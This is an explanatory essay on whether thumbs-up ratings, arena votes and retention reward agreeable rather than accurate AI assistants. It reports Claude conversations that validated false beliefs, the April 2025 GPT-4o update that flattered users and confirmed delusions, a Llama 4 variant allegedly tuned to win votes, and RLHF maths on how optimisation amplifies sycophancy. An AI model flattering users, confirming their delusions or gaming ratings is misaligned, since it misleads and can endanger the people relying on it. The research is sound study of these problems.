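In an experiment, researchers choose the questions and ask everyone for a rating, whereas users of a real assistant ask about their own work and lives and click thumbs-up or thumbs-down only when they feel like it. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) analysed 563,612 interactions that Claude users had rated between October 2024 and November 2025 in *Who's in Charge?*. Two of the four authors worked at Anthropic, which makes Claude. Thumbs-up made up 79.8 per cent of the ratings.

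### Ratings of conversations that could mislead

The researchers looked for conversations that could distort a user's beliefs, values or actions. An assistant might confirm a user's suspicion that the neighbours are spying on her. It might tell her that her partner is toxic and that she must leave, when she hasn't worked out what she wants from the relationship. Or it might write a message to her ex-boyfriend that she sends word for word, although it doesn't express what she feels.

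Claude Haiku 4.5 screened out conversations where these distortions could not arise, such as purely technical ones. Claude Opus 4.5 then graded the potential for each kind of distortion in the rest as none, mild, moderate or severe. More than 95 per cent of its grades were within one level of a human's. That is a fairly loose standard, because the researchers compared users' ratings only for moderate and severe cases, and an error of one level can move a mild case into that group.

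They also looked for signs that the distortion had actually happened, such as a user saying she had sent the message. The table compares the thumbs-up rates with the average for all rated interactions.

| What is distorted | Conversation could cause it | Transcript suggests it happened |
|---|---|---|
| Beliefs | Above average | Above average |
| Value judgements | Above average | Well below average |
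| Actions | Above average | Well below average |

In a separate sample of ordinary conversations, the assistant distorted beliefs mostly by validating what the user already thought and rarely by making things up. So when users gave high ratings to conversations that could distort beliefs, they were largely rewarding sycophancy.

Users probably rated distorted beliefs and distorted actions so differently because actions have visible results. A man who sends his ex-girlfriend a message that Claude wrote soon learns how she takes it. If it goes badly, he may return to the conversation to complain, and his rating then reflects the result. Someone who comes to believe that her family is spying on her gets no such feedback, and she may treat every odd coincidence as further proof. Most users who had adopted false beliefs went on believing them, although some had lost money or damaged their relationships.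 When such users check an answer against what they believe, a true answer would look wrong to them.

But part of the contrast comes from how the researchers identified these cases. Signs of a distorted action often included regret, and a user who writes "you made me do stupid things" is unlikely to click thumbs-up. Signs of a distorted belief included remarks that pleased users make, such as "you've opened my eyes". Users who sent a scripted message and never mentioned it again are in neither group. The low ratings suggest that some users would change their rating if asked later, but they don't show that people who act on an assistant's advice usually come to dislike it.

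The result for value judgements may also be based on very few cases. The same methods found no confirmed distortion of values in 1.5 million ordinary conversations from December 2025.

### Other explanations for the high ratings

Users choose whether to click the buttons, and Anthropic notes in its summary of the research that they are more likely to rate conversations that stand out as very good or very bad. The researchers also treated each rating as applying to the whole conversation, but a user who spent an hour having her suspicions confirmed might have clicked thumbs-up because the last answer contained a useful phone number.

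The data also don't show how the same user would have rated a more careful answer. Someone who asks "am I wrong?" and hears that she isn't may be easy to please, and might have approved of gentle disagreement too. The experiments by Cheng and colleagues and by Naveed and Fain are better evidence on this point because they randomly assigned people to different assistants.

Differences between topics could also explain part of this pattern. People asking for code can see when it fails, so they might give more thumbs-down than people asking about their relationships, whatever the assistant does. But topic can't explain all of it, because Sharma and colleagues found the same pattern in every subject area they looked at.

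Timing could explain some of the gap. The overall thumbs-up rate rose from 72.8 per cent in December 2024 to 83.7 per cent in October 2025, and conversations with the potential to distort also became more common over the year. A larger share of them therefore came from months when ratings were higher overall, which would put them above the yearly average even if users rated them no better than other conversations in the same month. This effect could add at most about four points, because no month's rate was above 83.7 per cent.

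Sharma and colleagues also compared how popular a subject was each month with how often conversations about it had the potential to distort. The correlation was 0.92 for mental health and −0.92 for software development. For mental health, both quantities rose over the 14 months, and two rising quantities will correlate strongly whatever the cause. The correlation therefore doesn't show that people come back for validation, though that could be part of the explanation.

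Some of these conversations may also have deserved their thumbs-up. A user who asks the assistant to write a difficult message or make a small decision may just want it done, and the researchers acknowledge that their results could reflect a lasting human wish to defer.

### What a reward model preferred

A common way to train an assistant is to train a *reward model*, which predicts which answers people prefer, and then adjust the assistant to produce answers that score well. Sharma and colleagues tested whether a reward model at Anthropic favoured the same conversations that users did.

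Claude Opus 4.5 wrote 3,600 conversations, each ending with a user's message that invited a distorting answer. The researchers kept the 360 most likely to get one. Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered each of these 32 times, and Opus judged which answers supported the distortion. The researchers then drew batches of different sizes from the answers to each message and kept the answer in each batch that the reward model scored highest. If the reward model tended to score distorting answers higher, their share among the winners should rise with batch size. The share did not change substantially.

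This reward model had learned from data meant to make an assistant helpful, honest and harmless. That training may have cancelled out a preference for answers that distort without creating a preference against them. Thumbs ratings alone might push an assistant harder toward such answers, as they may have done in the update that OpenAI withdrew in April 2025.

In one test conversation, a tired user who had a report due at five o'clock and hadn't eaten by one asked the assistant to "just decide for me". In both answers the paper prints, the assistant told him to stop and eat. One gave him a firm plan for the next hour and scored 0.838, while the other ended with a question about which option sounded more doable and scored −0.139. Opus classified the firm plan as the distorting answer, but many people would call it the better one. The researchers say Opus sometimes classified answers with identical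 advice differently, depending only on whether the assistant added a phrase such as "you know best".

### Votes between two anonymous answers

Public voting sites let users compare answers, which thumbs-up buttons don't. The best known started as Chatbot Arena, later became LMArena and is now called Arena. As LMArena describes it, a visitor enters a prompt, sees answers from two unnamed models side by side and votes for the better one. Because the models are anonymous, their reputations can't influence the vote. Arena reports more than 82 million votes and over 10 million users a month.

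Two answers that disagree can also alert a voter to an error, but someone who is only trying out the site has little reason to check which is right.

Arena turns votes into a ranking with the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each AI model a strength, β. The chance that model A beats model B depends on the difference between their strengths:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(βA − βB))

Two equally strong models each win half the time. If one model is stronger by 0.5, it wins about 62 per cent of the time, and if it is stronger by 1, about 73 per cent. A computer finds the strengths that best fit all the votes.

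A model's strength in this sense includes everything that wins votes. In terms of the rating equation, β combines liking (wL × L) with visible accuracy (wQ × c × Q), and we can't tell from the votes alone how much each contributes.

### Adjusting the ranking for style

In August 2024 the group that ran the site, LMSYS, tried to separate the two. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) explains how it added style to the equation:

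P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(βA − βB + γz))

Here z is the difference in style between the two answers, such as how much longer A's is, and γ is how much that difference affects votes. LMSYS measured length in tokens, which are words or parts of words, and divided the difference in length by the combined length of both answers. A difference of 20 tokens therefore counts for much more between answers of 20 and 40 tokens (20/60, or 0.33) than between answers of 500 and 520 (20/1,020, or 0.02). LMSYS then put all the measures of style on a common scale.

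The regression can estimate γ from the votes because each model's answers vary in length. If a model wins more often when its answer is longer than its opponent's, the regression attributes the extra wins to length rather than to the model.

Length had by far the largest effect, with a coefficient of 0.249, compared with 0.019 to 0.031 for lists, headings and bold text. When LMSYS left length out of the analysis, the coefficient for lists was 0.111. Much of the apparent preference for lists was therefore a preference for longer answers.

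Suppose a wordy model beats a terse one in 55 per cent of votes, which makes its β higher by 0.20. If its answers are typically longer by one unit on the common scale, length alone accounts for a lead of 0.25. Subtracting that puts the wordy model 0.05 behind, so the terse one would win about 51 per cent of votes at equal length. The win rate and the difference in length are invented, but adjustments of this size reordered the real ranking. The table shows some models' positions before and after the adjustment, with ties sharing a rank.

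| Model | All prompts | Hard prompts |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4o (latest) | 1 → 1 | 1 → 1 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 → 4 | 2 → 1 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 16 → 10 | 14 → 7 |
| GPT-4o mini | 6 → 11 | 4 → 11 |
| Grok-2 mini | 6 → 18 | 5 → 13 |

GPT-4o mini and Grok-2 mini ranked above Claude 3 Opus, a much larger model, before the adjustment and below it afterward. These models are long out of date, but the change shows how much a ranking by votes can depend on presentation.

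The adjusted ranking is also an imperfect measure of quality. LMSYS points out that a longer answer may be better because it is longer, for instance if it works through a problem step by step. In that case, the adjustment removes credit the model deserved. To separate length from quality, researchers would have to show randomly chosen voters longer and shorter versions of the same answer.

Other voting sites have adopted similar adjustments. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Tech Report* (2025) describes a ranking that also corrects for loading time, since voters might otherwise reward a model for being fast.

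### Tone and the Llama 4 dispute

Chen, Chiang and colleagues extended the adjustment to emojis and tone in *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* (April 2025). Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash classified the tone of each model's replies on a five-point scale from very negative to very positive. Very positive replies beat neutral ones 64 per cent of the time and negative ones 78 per cent of the time. Very negative replies also beat neutral ones 54 per cent of the time, probably because some visitors had asked the model to "roast" them.

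These win rates aren't adjusted for response length or model quality. The regression adjusts for both, and its coefficients were only 0.029 for a very positive tone and −0.026 for a neutral one, compared with 0.238 for length. Emojis had almost no effect by themselves. This fits the experiments by Cheng and colleagues, in which agreement affected ratings much more than tone did. Arena's adjustments don't cover agreement, so a model that endorsed users' opinions in a dry, academic style would keep any votes it gained by agreeing.

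Adjusting the ranking for tone as well as format lowered Grok-3 and an experimental version of Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, and raised Claude 3.7.

The Llama model caused a dispute that month because the version that had done well on the site was not the one Meta released to the public. Surge AI, a company that sells human-rated training data, accuses Meta of tuning the experimental version specifically to win votes. According to Surge, the model responded to "what time is it?" with bullet points, bold text and emojis but no simple answer. The model's fall in rank after the adjustment is consistent with tuning for style, but it can't show what Meta intended, and Grok-3 also fell.

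### Do voters notice errors?

Surge also checked 500 votes from the site and disagreed with 52 per cent of them. In one case, the winning answer had made up something Dorothy says in *The Wizard of Oz*. The sample was probably unusual, or many of the pairs were close enough for sensible people to disagree. Otherwise, the figure would mean that the votes contained no information about quality, because Surge and the voters would have disagreed about half the time if both had picked winners at random. Surge also has a commercial interest in showing that free public votes are unreliable.

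Wu and Aji (2025) provide better evidence in *Style Over Substance*. They had crowdworkers, experts and AI models compare answers containing deliberate flaws. Answers with factual errors got better ratings than answers that were too short or had grammatical mistakes. A short answer is easier to spot than a wrong date, which takes knowledge or a search to catch. When Wu and Aji asked for separate scores on different qualities, including accuracy, the AI judges did considerably better, but the crowdworkers did not improve significantly. Asking about accuracy separately does little to help people who can't tell whether an answer is accurate.

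Arena now says that votes may not always reflect factual accuracy, because checking claims by hand is slow. In July 2026 it introduced a ranking that combines votes with fact-checks of a random sample of contests. A fact-check can lower a model's position even if no voter noticed the error. But at launch, visitors saw this ranking only if they switched it on, so a developer who wanted to impress casual visitors still had the most to gain from winning votes.

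Later that month the site also began estimating a model's score before enough people had voted on it. The estimates come from reward models trained on millions of past votes, according to Arena's *Product Changelog*. If voters favoured long answers or missed factual errors, the estimates will probably reflect that. In October Arena added an index for AI agents, which carry out tasks on a user's behalf. It covers unauthorised actions, false attribution and "deceptive completion", all of which a user could easily miss when reading an agent's report of its work.

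### Votes and tests of ability

Defenders of voting can reply that strong models generally rank highest, so votes must track ability fairly well. A result from AlpacaEval, a test in which an AI model judges other models' answers, seems to support them. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (2024) reports a rank correlation of 0.94 between this test and the votes on Chatbot Arena. Correcting the test for answer length raised the correlation to 0.98.

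But the AI judge is also expressing a preference, so its ranking could match the voters' ranking because the judge and the voters share the same tastes. *Style Outweighs Substance* (Feuer et al., 2025) found that AI judges' preferences did not correlate with tests of knowledge, safety or the ability to follow instructions. This doesn't show that human votes fail in the same way, but it does make agreement with an AI judge poor evidence that voters reward knowledge.

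A high correlation can also hide large errors among the best models. If a pleasant style lifted the seventh-best of 20 models to first place and the best dropped to seventh, the rank correlation with true ability would still be about 0.95, because the other 18 models would be in their correct places. Votes can therefore separate strong models from weak ones well and still be a poor guide to which of two strong models is better.

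How well votes reflect ability probably also depends on the prompt. In 2024, before LMSYS adjusted for style, Claude 3.5 Sonnet ranked sixth on all prompts but second on hard ones, which suggests that voters gave its ability more weight when the task was demanding. But GPT-4o mini fell from fourth to eleventh on hard prompts after the adjustment, so style still won it votes on these prompts, whose answers aren't necessarily easy to check.

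Votes should be most reliable when the voter can check the answer immediately, for example by running the code or counting the lines of a sonnet. They should also work well when she already knows the answer and is testing the model. Arena recommends expert prompts for telling leading models apart, which makes sense if the people who write them can judge the replies. Votes should be least reliable on questions like the ISA allowance, where the voter is asking because she doesn't know the answer.

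Developers often choose between two versions of the same assistant, which are likely to be much closer in ability than two models picked at random from a ranking. If one version answers 80 per cent of questions correctly, the other answers 82 per cent, and their errors mostly overlap, they will differ in correctness on at most about one question in five, but they can differ in length and tone on every question. A small, consistent preference for one style could then decide the vote, even among people who care far more about accuracy.

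## Do people stay with the assistant they like or the one that works?

A thumbs-up takes a second, and the user loses nothing by giving one to a wrong answer. Coming back takes time and renewing a subscription takes money, so one might expect retention to follow the quality of the work more closely than ratings do. OpenAI makes this argument. In *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, a *New York Times* report, Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) quote a spokesperson who said the company looks at whether users return "because that shows ChatGPT is useful enough to come back to".

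There is some evidence that people stay with the assistant that works. Brynjolfsson, Collis and Eggers (2026) estimated how much Americans would have to be paid to give up AI tools, and nothing predicted the amount better than how often a person used them. But the amount is the user's own estimate of what the tools are worth, and someone who can't see an assistant's mistakes may both use it too much and value it too highly.

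People also leave because they got what they needed. A saver who learns that her ISA allowance is £20,000 has no need to ask again, but she might come back within minutes if the answer was vague.

### Returning without benefiting

A company that only wants its users to be happy can still make them worse off by giving them more of whatever they consume. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) illustrates this with a party guest who eats nearly a whole bowl of potato chips without meaning to. The host sees the nearly empty bowl and refills it, although the guest was hoping somebody would take it away. Refilling the bowl would have been right if it had held salad.

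In their model, each user has an impulsive self and a thoughtful one, and only what the thoughtful self gains counts as a real benefit. The thoughtful self decides whether to open the app. After each post or video, the impulsive self may carry on automatically. If it doesn't, the thoughtful self decides whether to stay.

Kleinberg and colleagues had social media in mind, but the same arithmetic applies to conversations with an assistant. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a user wants five exchanges on average. Each is worth 1.5 to her and takes time she could have spent on something worth 1, so she gains 2.5 in all. Any further exchange is worth nothing to her and takes the same time, so she loses 1. If p is the chance that impulse keeps her going after each exchange, she stays for an average of p / (1 − p) extra exchanges.

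| Chance that impulse carries her on | Extra exchanges | Total exchanges | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 1 | 6 | 1.5 |
| 2/3 | 2 | 7 | 0.5 |
| 3/4 | 3 | 8 | −0.5 |

A company that moved from the first row to the second would see longer conversations in its A/B test and would probably keep the change, even though the user would gain only a third as much. If it moved to the next row, the user would be better off without the assistant and would quit. Kleinberg and colleagues note that people who announce they are deleting an account are often the heaviest users.

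In this model, returning is a better sign of benefit than staying, because the thoughtful self decides whether to return and knows roughly what a visit is worth. An assistant's user may not know this. The saver, for example, would count the pleasant wrong answer as a benefit, so both of her selves would be happy to come back.

OpenAI and researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology surveyed more than 4,000 ChatGPT users and ran a month-long study of 981 people. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, the people who used ChatGPT most had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. This doesn't show that ChatGPT harmed them, since lonely or unhappy people may use it more, but it does make frequent use an unreliable sign that a person is doing well.

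### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The best-documented case of return rates influencing a release is an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, that OpenAI withdrew within days. The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone, including better use of memory, fresher data and user feedback. One change added thumbs-up and thumbs-down data as a reward signal, a score the model is trained to increase. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

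Hill and Valentino-DeVries, who interviewed more than 40 current and former employees, describe how the company chose the version it released. Engineers made many candidates and kept a handful with the highest scores for intelligence and safety. Four employees said that in A/B tests, users preferred the responses of one candidate, known internally as HH, and were more likely to come back to it daily.

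The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone disagreed because it thought HH was too eager to prolong conversations and validate users. OpenAI says some of its expert testers also thought the model "felt" slightly off. The company had discussed the risk of sycophancy for some time, but its release process did not test for it. OpenAI therefore had to weigh a few people's unease against good test scores and happy users, and it sided with the users.

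OpenAI began the release on Thursday 24 April and completed it the next day. The company's most vocal users hated the result. One asked, as a joke, whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and ChatGPT replied that it "has potential". Late on Sunday OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the flattery. On Monday 28 April it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

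OpenAI later called the launch "the wrong call" and promised to block releases over problems of this kind even when A/B tests look good. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and promised to weigh long-term satisfaction heavily.

That explanation fits the thumbs ratings better than the return rates. If the four employees are right, the return rates also favoured HH, even though they covered days rather than seconds. Measuring over a longer period helps only if users learn something in the meantime, and in the three-week study by Ibrahim and colleagues, the appeal of a sycophantic assistant did not wear off.

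The complaints are evidence that many people dislike flattery, but they don't contradict the A/B test. A return rate averages over all users. If four users in a hundred started coming back daily and one left in disgust, the rate would rise by three points, and the user who left might be the one who posted a complaint. Public posts also made the flattery easier to recognise. A user who is told that her business idea is brilliant may believe it until she sees similar praise for somebody else's soggy cereal. OpenAI withdrew HH before anyone could learn whether the users who complained would leave.

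The version OpenAI restored was also sycophantic. Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, said that "the last couple of" updates had gone too far, and according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries these included the March version that replaced HH. Some people talked to ChatGPT for hours every day that spring and summer while it confirmed their delusions. Anyone using daily return rates to measure satisfaction would have counted them as satisfied. The reporters found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine went to hospital and three died.

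### Removing a model that people liked

On 7 August 2025 OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5, which was more capable and validated users less. Many users protested under the hashtag #keep4o, and within days OpenAI brought GPT-4o back as an option.

*Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) analysed 1,482 English-language posts from the first nine days. About 27 per cent expressed attachment to GPT-4o as a companion or friend, and 13 per cent said they depended on it for work. One user wrote "I don't care if your new model is smarter" and compared GPT-5 to a clever but unpleasant person, much like the way people describe a competent jerk.

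Wu (2026), in *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*, followed the protest until March 2026 and used a language model to classify 61,846 posts in 38 languages. Of the 22,879 that gave a reason for keeping GPT-4o, 37 per cent mentioned trust or a continuing relationship, 31 per cent the model's style or the quality of its responses, and 28 per cent the lack of an equivalent replacement. A post could count under two reasons. The second category combines style with response quality, so it can't show how many people missed each.

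*Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) treats the protest as grief over a lost attachment rather than a rational judgement about capability. That seems right for many posters, but not all. Some had spent months learning how to get good work out of GPT-4o and found GPT-5 less creative. A familiar tool can be more useful to someone than a better one she doesn't know well. The posts also come from a tiny group of users. Lai's sample had 381 accounts and Wu's had 6,270, when ChatGPT had hundreds of millions of users.

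OpenAI responded to them anyway, and had a commercial reason to do so. In October 2025 the head of ChatGPT, Nick Turley, told staff that the safer version wasn't connecting with users, according to four employees who spoke to Hill and Valentino-DeVries. He declared a "Code Orange" and linked to a memo whose goals included increasing daily users by 5 per cent by the end of the year. OpenAI (2026) says that feedback from people who preferred GPT-4o's warmth directly shaped the next two models, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. Users could now choose a friendly style and adjust how warm and enthusiastic the assistant sounded.

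By late January 2026, only 0.1 per cent of users still chose GPT-4o each day, and OpenAI retired it from ChatGPT on 13 February. Fortune (2026) estimated that group at about 100,000 people, assuming ChatGPT had 100 million daily users. If ChatGPT had several hundred million, as the *New York Times* report implies, the group would be several times larger.

The low share does not necessarily show that nearly everyone will accept a more capable model in place of a more likeable one. GPT-5.2 was the default, so choosing another model took extra effort. OpenAI had also made the newer models warmer, so users no longer had to give up much warmth to get the extra capability. The 0.1 per cent is also a share of all users, while the people who had asked for GPT-4o back were paying customers. If only one user in 20 could choose GPT-4o, 2 per cent of those users did.

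### How long subscribers stay

Egan, Russel and colleagues (2026), in *Competition in Generative AI*, analysed the card payments of 174 million US consumers and found that about 2.9 per cent were paying for a major AI service in April 2026. After a year, between 20 and 45 per cent of customers were still paying, depending on the provider. According to 凤凰网's *哈佛研究：美国仅2.9%消费者为AI付费* (2026), a Chinese news article on the study, OpenAI kept the largest share of its customers among the AI providers, while Netflix and Spotify kept close to 70 per cent of theirs.

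Companies that sell market data publish higher figures for ChatGPT in reports such as YipitData's *ChatGPT Subscribers Paying for Claude Had Lower Retention* and Earnest Analytics' undated *ChatGPT and Anthropic top paid AI Tools by retention*.

| Source | Whom it followed | Still paying for ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| Egan and colleagues, as reported by 凤凰网 | People who had just paid for the first time | 77% after a month, about 45% after a year |
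| YipitData | People already paying in December 2025 | 80.4% after six months, or 72.5% if they also paid for Claude |
| Earnest Analytics | Paying customers | 89% after three months, 74% after nine |

The first two rows are more consistent than they look. If 77 per cent of subscribers remain after one month and 45 per cent after twelve, 23 per cent leave in the first month and about 5 per cent of the rest leave in each later month. At that rate, about 75 per cent of those who stay past the first month would still be paying six months later. That is fairly close to YipitData's figure, which may be somewhat high because the company misses some cancellations. Much of the loss therefore comes from people who try the service briefly, perhaps for a single job, and those who stay longer are fairly loyal.

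None of these figures separates the effects of likeability and competence. A subscriber may stay because the assistant does good work, because she likes it, or because she forgot to cancel.

### The case that competence keeps users

Egan and colleagues found that switching rises around major releases. When OpenAI or Anthropic released a stronger model, the share of people who switched to that company or resubscribed rose by about 25 per cent that month, 凤凰网 reports. Consumers also had much weaker preferences for a particular provider than for AI in general, and increasingly saw the services as close substitutes. These findings are evidence against the idea that most paying users are attached to one assistant's personality.

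YipitData's comparison suggests the same thing. People who pay for both ChatGPT and Claude can compare them on their own work, and they dropped ChatGPT more often than other ChatGPT subscribers did. However, they may just have wanted to stop paying for two assistants.

A release also brings publicity. Claude's paid subscriptions more than doubled in early 2026, but EMARKETER's *Claude's paid subscriber surge reveals competitive shift in consumer AI* attributes this partly to viral marketing and a public clash with the US Department of Defense. App-store data show a different pattern from card payments. A study of seven assistants summarised by the University of Maryland's Smith School found that major launches tended to coincide with growth for the whole category, with little sign that the leading models took users from one another. Both findings could be true, because people can install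 a second app for free but have to pay for a second subscription.

People who switch in the month of a release are also acting largely on a promise of competence. Khadpe and colleagues examined the effect of such promises in a 2020 study, *Conceptual Metaphors Impact Perceptions of Human-AI Collaboration*. They had 260 people use a chatbot that a human was secretly operating, and varied only how they described it beforehand. People were more drawn to try a system that was described as competent. After using it, however, they rated the chatbot higher and were more willing to keep using it if it had been described as less competent. The study measured stated intention rather than actual return, but it suggests that a reputation for competence can be more effective at attracting users than at keeping them.

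The most detailed argument that competence keeps users comes from a vendor, OpenRouter, a marketplace that gives developers and others access to hundreds of AI models. In *State of AI*, Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues (2025), who work at OpenRouter and the investment firm a16z, grouped users by the month in which they first tried a model. About 40 per cent of those who started with Claude 4 Sonnet in May 2025 or Gemini 2.5 Pro in June 2025 were still active in the fifth month, a far higher share than among people who started later. The researchers suggest that some users have a job no earlier model could do, and that these users stay with the first model that can do it, even after rivals catch up. No group stayed long with Gemini 2.0 Flash or Llama 4 Maverick, which the researchers take as a sign that neither was the first to do such a job.

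The difference between early and late starters is a problem for this argument, because both groups used the same model, so its ability can't explain why one group stayed and the other left. Early starters may have been more enthusiastic or had harder problems, and late starters had more alternatives. Developers who have built software around a model may also keep it because replacing it would be inconvenient.

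Some DeepSeek users left and then came back, which may be a better sign of competence. Aubakirova and colleagues suggest that these users had tried other models and found DeepSeek a better fit, which would make their return an informed choice. But DeepSeek was also cheap, so they may have come back for the price.

*Demand for LLMs* (2025) found in OpenRouter's data that users adopted improved models within weeks, but demand for particular models persisted even though switching seemed easy. Those models may have strengths that standard tests miss, or they may benefit from their brand or from working well with popular coding tools.

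Card records show who paid, and OpenRouter's records show who sent a request, but neither shows whether the answers were right. No public dataset appears to link retention to the accuracy of the answers users received. The argument that competence retains users therefore depends on timing and the assumption that newer models give better answers to the people who switch to them.

### Companionship, advice and checkable work

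Retention has an advantage over an instant rating because users have time to discover mistakes before they decide whether to return. In the rating equation, checkability can rise during that time, perhaps far enough for accuracy to outweigh liking. How soon that happens, if it ever does, depends on what people use the assistant for.

Accuracy hardly affects whether people keep using a companion chatbot. Chai Research, whose app lets people chat with AI characters, showed this in the 2023 paper *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users*. The company trained a reward model on signs of engagement in past conversations, then had the chatbot draft several replies to each message and send the one that scored highest. In A/B tests on groups of 10,000 new users, conversations became up to 70 per cent longer and retention rose by more than 30 per cent, with no change to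 the underlying model or its knowledge. That model was weak by today's standards, and the company was reporting on its own product, but the experiment is unusual in measuring whether users returned rather than whether they said they would.

People who use an assistant for company may well come back because it benefits them, but they may also come back out of the kind of habit that Kleinberg and colleagues describe. The return rate is the same in both cases. This kind of use is common, and Aubakirova and colleagues found that roleplay and storytelling made up more than half of the use of open-source models on OpenRouter.

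Personal advice is harder to judge, and it makes up a growing share of requests. Practical advice, a broader category, now accounts for 28.1 per cent of ChatGPT requests, and coding help for 4.6 per cent (Rijo, 2026, *Writing drops from 34% to 21% of ChatGPT requests since July 2024*). A saver who pays too much into her ISA on an assistant's advice could use it every day for a year before the tax authority writes to her. Until then, how often she returns depends on how much she likes the assistant and how well it answers questions she can check.

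People also use ChatGPT more often and for a wider range of tasks over time, according to OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026). Someone who came back because it helped her with a spreadsheet may later ask about her pension. Her continued use would then be good evidence that it helps with spreadsheets, but almost no evidence that it answers pension questions well.

Competence should influence users' choice of assistant most in work they can check, such as code. Willison (2026), a software developer, says that programmers began to rely on coding agents every day in November 2025, when new models made the agents dependable. An analyst quoted in PYMNTS's *The Revenue Models Behind Today's Top AI Platforms* says that measurable gains in coding and complex document work drew developers and professional teams to Claude. Neither source is a survey of why customers switched. In *The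 Emerging Market for Intelligence*, Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues (2025) found frequent turnover among the leading models, although most firms concentrated their use on one model at a time.

Even so, a programmer may renew her subscription many times before a security hole in the assistant's code comes to light.

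## How does training on approval change the assistant?

Training on ratings produces a new version of the assistant that does more of whatever raters approved of, whereas picking the better-rated of two finished versions gives a developer only what one of them already does. The usual training method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), has three steps.

The developer starts by collecting comparisons, in which people see two answers to the same message and pick the one they prefer.

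Next, the developer trains a reward model that gives each answer a score. The formula Arena uses to rank models also works for single answers. If one answer scores 0.6 higher than another, people should prefer it about 65 per cent of the time. The developer adjusts the reward model until its scores fit the recorded choices as well as possible. The reward model can then score millions of answers that nobody has read.

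Finally, the developer trains the assistant to write answers that score well. Too much of this can lead the assistant to exploit quirks of the reward model, so the developer also penalises it for moving away from its starting point. Training then aims to maximise:

average reward − τ × average of log(new probability ÷ old probability)

The second average, known as the KL divergence, measures how far the assistant has moved, and τ (tau) sets the size of the penalty. At the maximum, shifting a little probability from one answer to another can't raise the total. That is true only if reward − τ × log(new probability ÷ old probability) is the same for every answer, and rearranging this gives a standard result:

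new probability ∝ old probability × exp(reward ÷ τ)

The sign ∝ means "is proportional to". A smaller τ weakens the penalty, which makes optimisation stronger. Real training only approximates this formula, but it is a good guide to the direction in which training will change an assistant's behaviour.

### How a small bias grows

Suppose all the raters are like the saver who thinks the ISA allowance is £25,000. With the weights from the first section and c = 0.2, the agreeable wrong answer scores 1 and the correct one scores 0.4. Suppose also that the reward model learns these scores exactly and the assistant initially answers correctly 80 per cent of the time.

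At τ = 0.5, the correct answer gets a weight of 0.8 × exp(0.4 ÷ 0.5), or 1.78, and the wrong one gets 0.2 × exp(1 ÷ 0.5), or 1.48. The trained assistant is therefore correct about 55 per cent of the time, which is 1.78 ÷ (1.78 + 1.48). The table gives the share of correct answers for other values.

| Optimisation | c = 0.2 | c = 0.5 | c = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| τ = 1 | 69% | 80% | 92% |
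| τ = 0.5 | 55% | 80% | 97% |
| τ = 0.2 | 17% | 80% | 99.8% |

Training on approval nearly eliminates errors when raters can see them, but it makes most answers wrong when raters can't. At c = 0.2, only about 65 per cent of raters would pick the wrong answer, but at τ = 0.2 the assistant gives it 83 per cent of the time. A much smaller bias can also make most answers wrong under stronger optimisation. If 52.5 per cent of raters favoured the wrong answer, a gap in score of only 0.1, the assistant would fall from 80 to 35 per cent correct at τ = 0.05.

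The effect also depends on how often the assistant was correct before training, because this training only reweights answers that the assistant might already give. An assistant that began at 99.9 per cent correct would still be correct about 98 per cent of the time at τ = 0.2. The danger is greatest on questions that the assistant sometimes answers correctly and sometimes doesn't.

### The condition for amplification

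There are many ways to word a correction or an agreement, and each wording gets its own reward. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) show in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* that, in this general case, training makes agreement with a false claim more common exactly when the average of exp(reward ÷ τ) is higher for the starting model's agreeing answers than for its correcting ones. When optimisation is weak, this amounts to the agreeing answers having a higher average reward.

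Under strong optimisation, a few unusually high-scoring answers can outweigh the rest. Suppose every correction scores 1, while nine in ten agreeing answers score 0 and the tenth, which is very charming, scores 3. Agreeing answers average only 0.3, so the reward model seems to favour the truth. An assistant that starts out correct 80 per cent of the time improves to 83 per cent under weaker optimisation (τ = 2) but drops to 42 per cent under stronger optimisation (τ = 0.5). A developer who saw an improvement after a little training could therefore make the assistant less accurate by training it harder.

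Shapira and colleagues trace the bias to comparisons between an answer that agrees with the user and one that corrects her, because only these pairs can teach the reward model to prefer one kind over the other. Balancing the opinions in the data doesn't help. If one user thinks the allowance is £25,000, another thinks it is £15,000, and both prefer to hear that they are right, the reward model learns to reward agreement whatever the user thinks.

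They also conjecture that the bias is stronger when the person who wrote the message also rates the answers, because she may believe the misconception she expressed. Thumbs-up ratings nearly always come from that person. The conjecture is untested, but it fits the finding that impression management works better on the interviewer it targets than on an observer.

To measure how common the bias is, the researchers took factual questions on which a simulated user suggested a wrong answer or challenged the model's first reply. They generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting answers for each question and scored them with publicly available reward models. The agreeing answers had higher average scores on roughly 30 to 40 per cent of questions. The researchers then generated several answers to each question and kept the highest-scoring one. As the number of answers grew, sycophancy rose on the questions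 where agreement had scored higher and fell on the rest.

By this measure, approval training should make an assistant more truthful on two thirds of questions. Users whose questions fall in the other third don't get this benefit, and they have no way to tell.

### Penalising agreement

Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting a penalty from the reward whenever an answer agrees with a false claim. The penalty is:

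λ = τ × log(average of exp(reward ÷ τ) for agreeing answers ÷ the same average for correcting answers)

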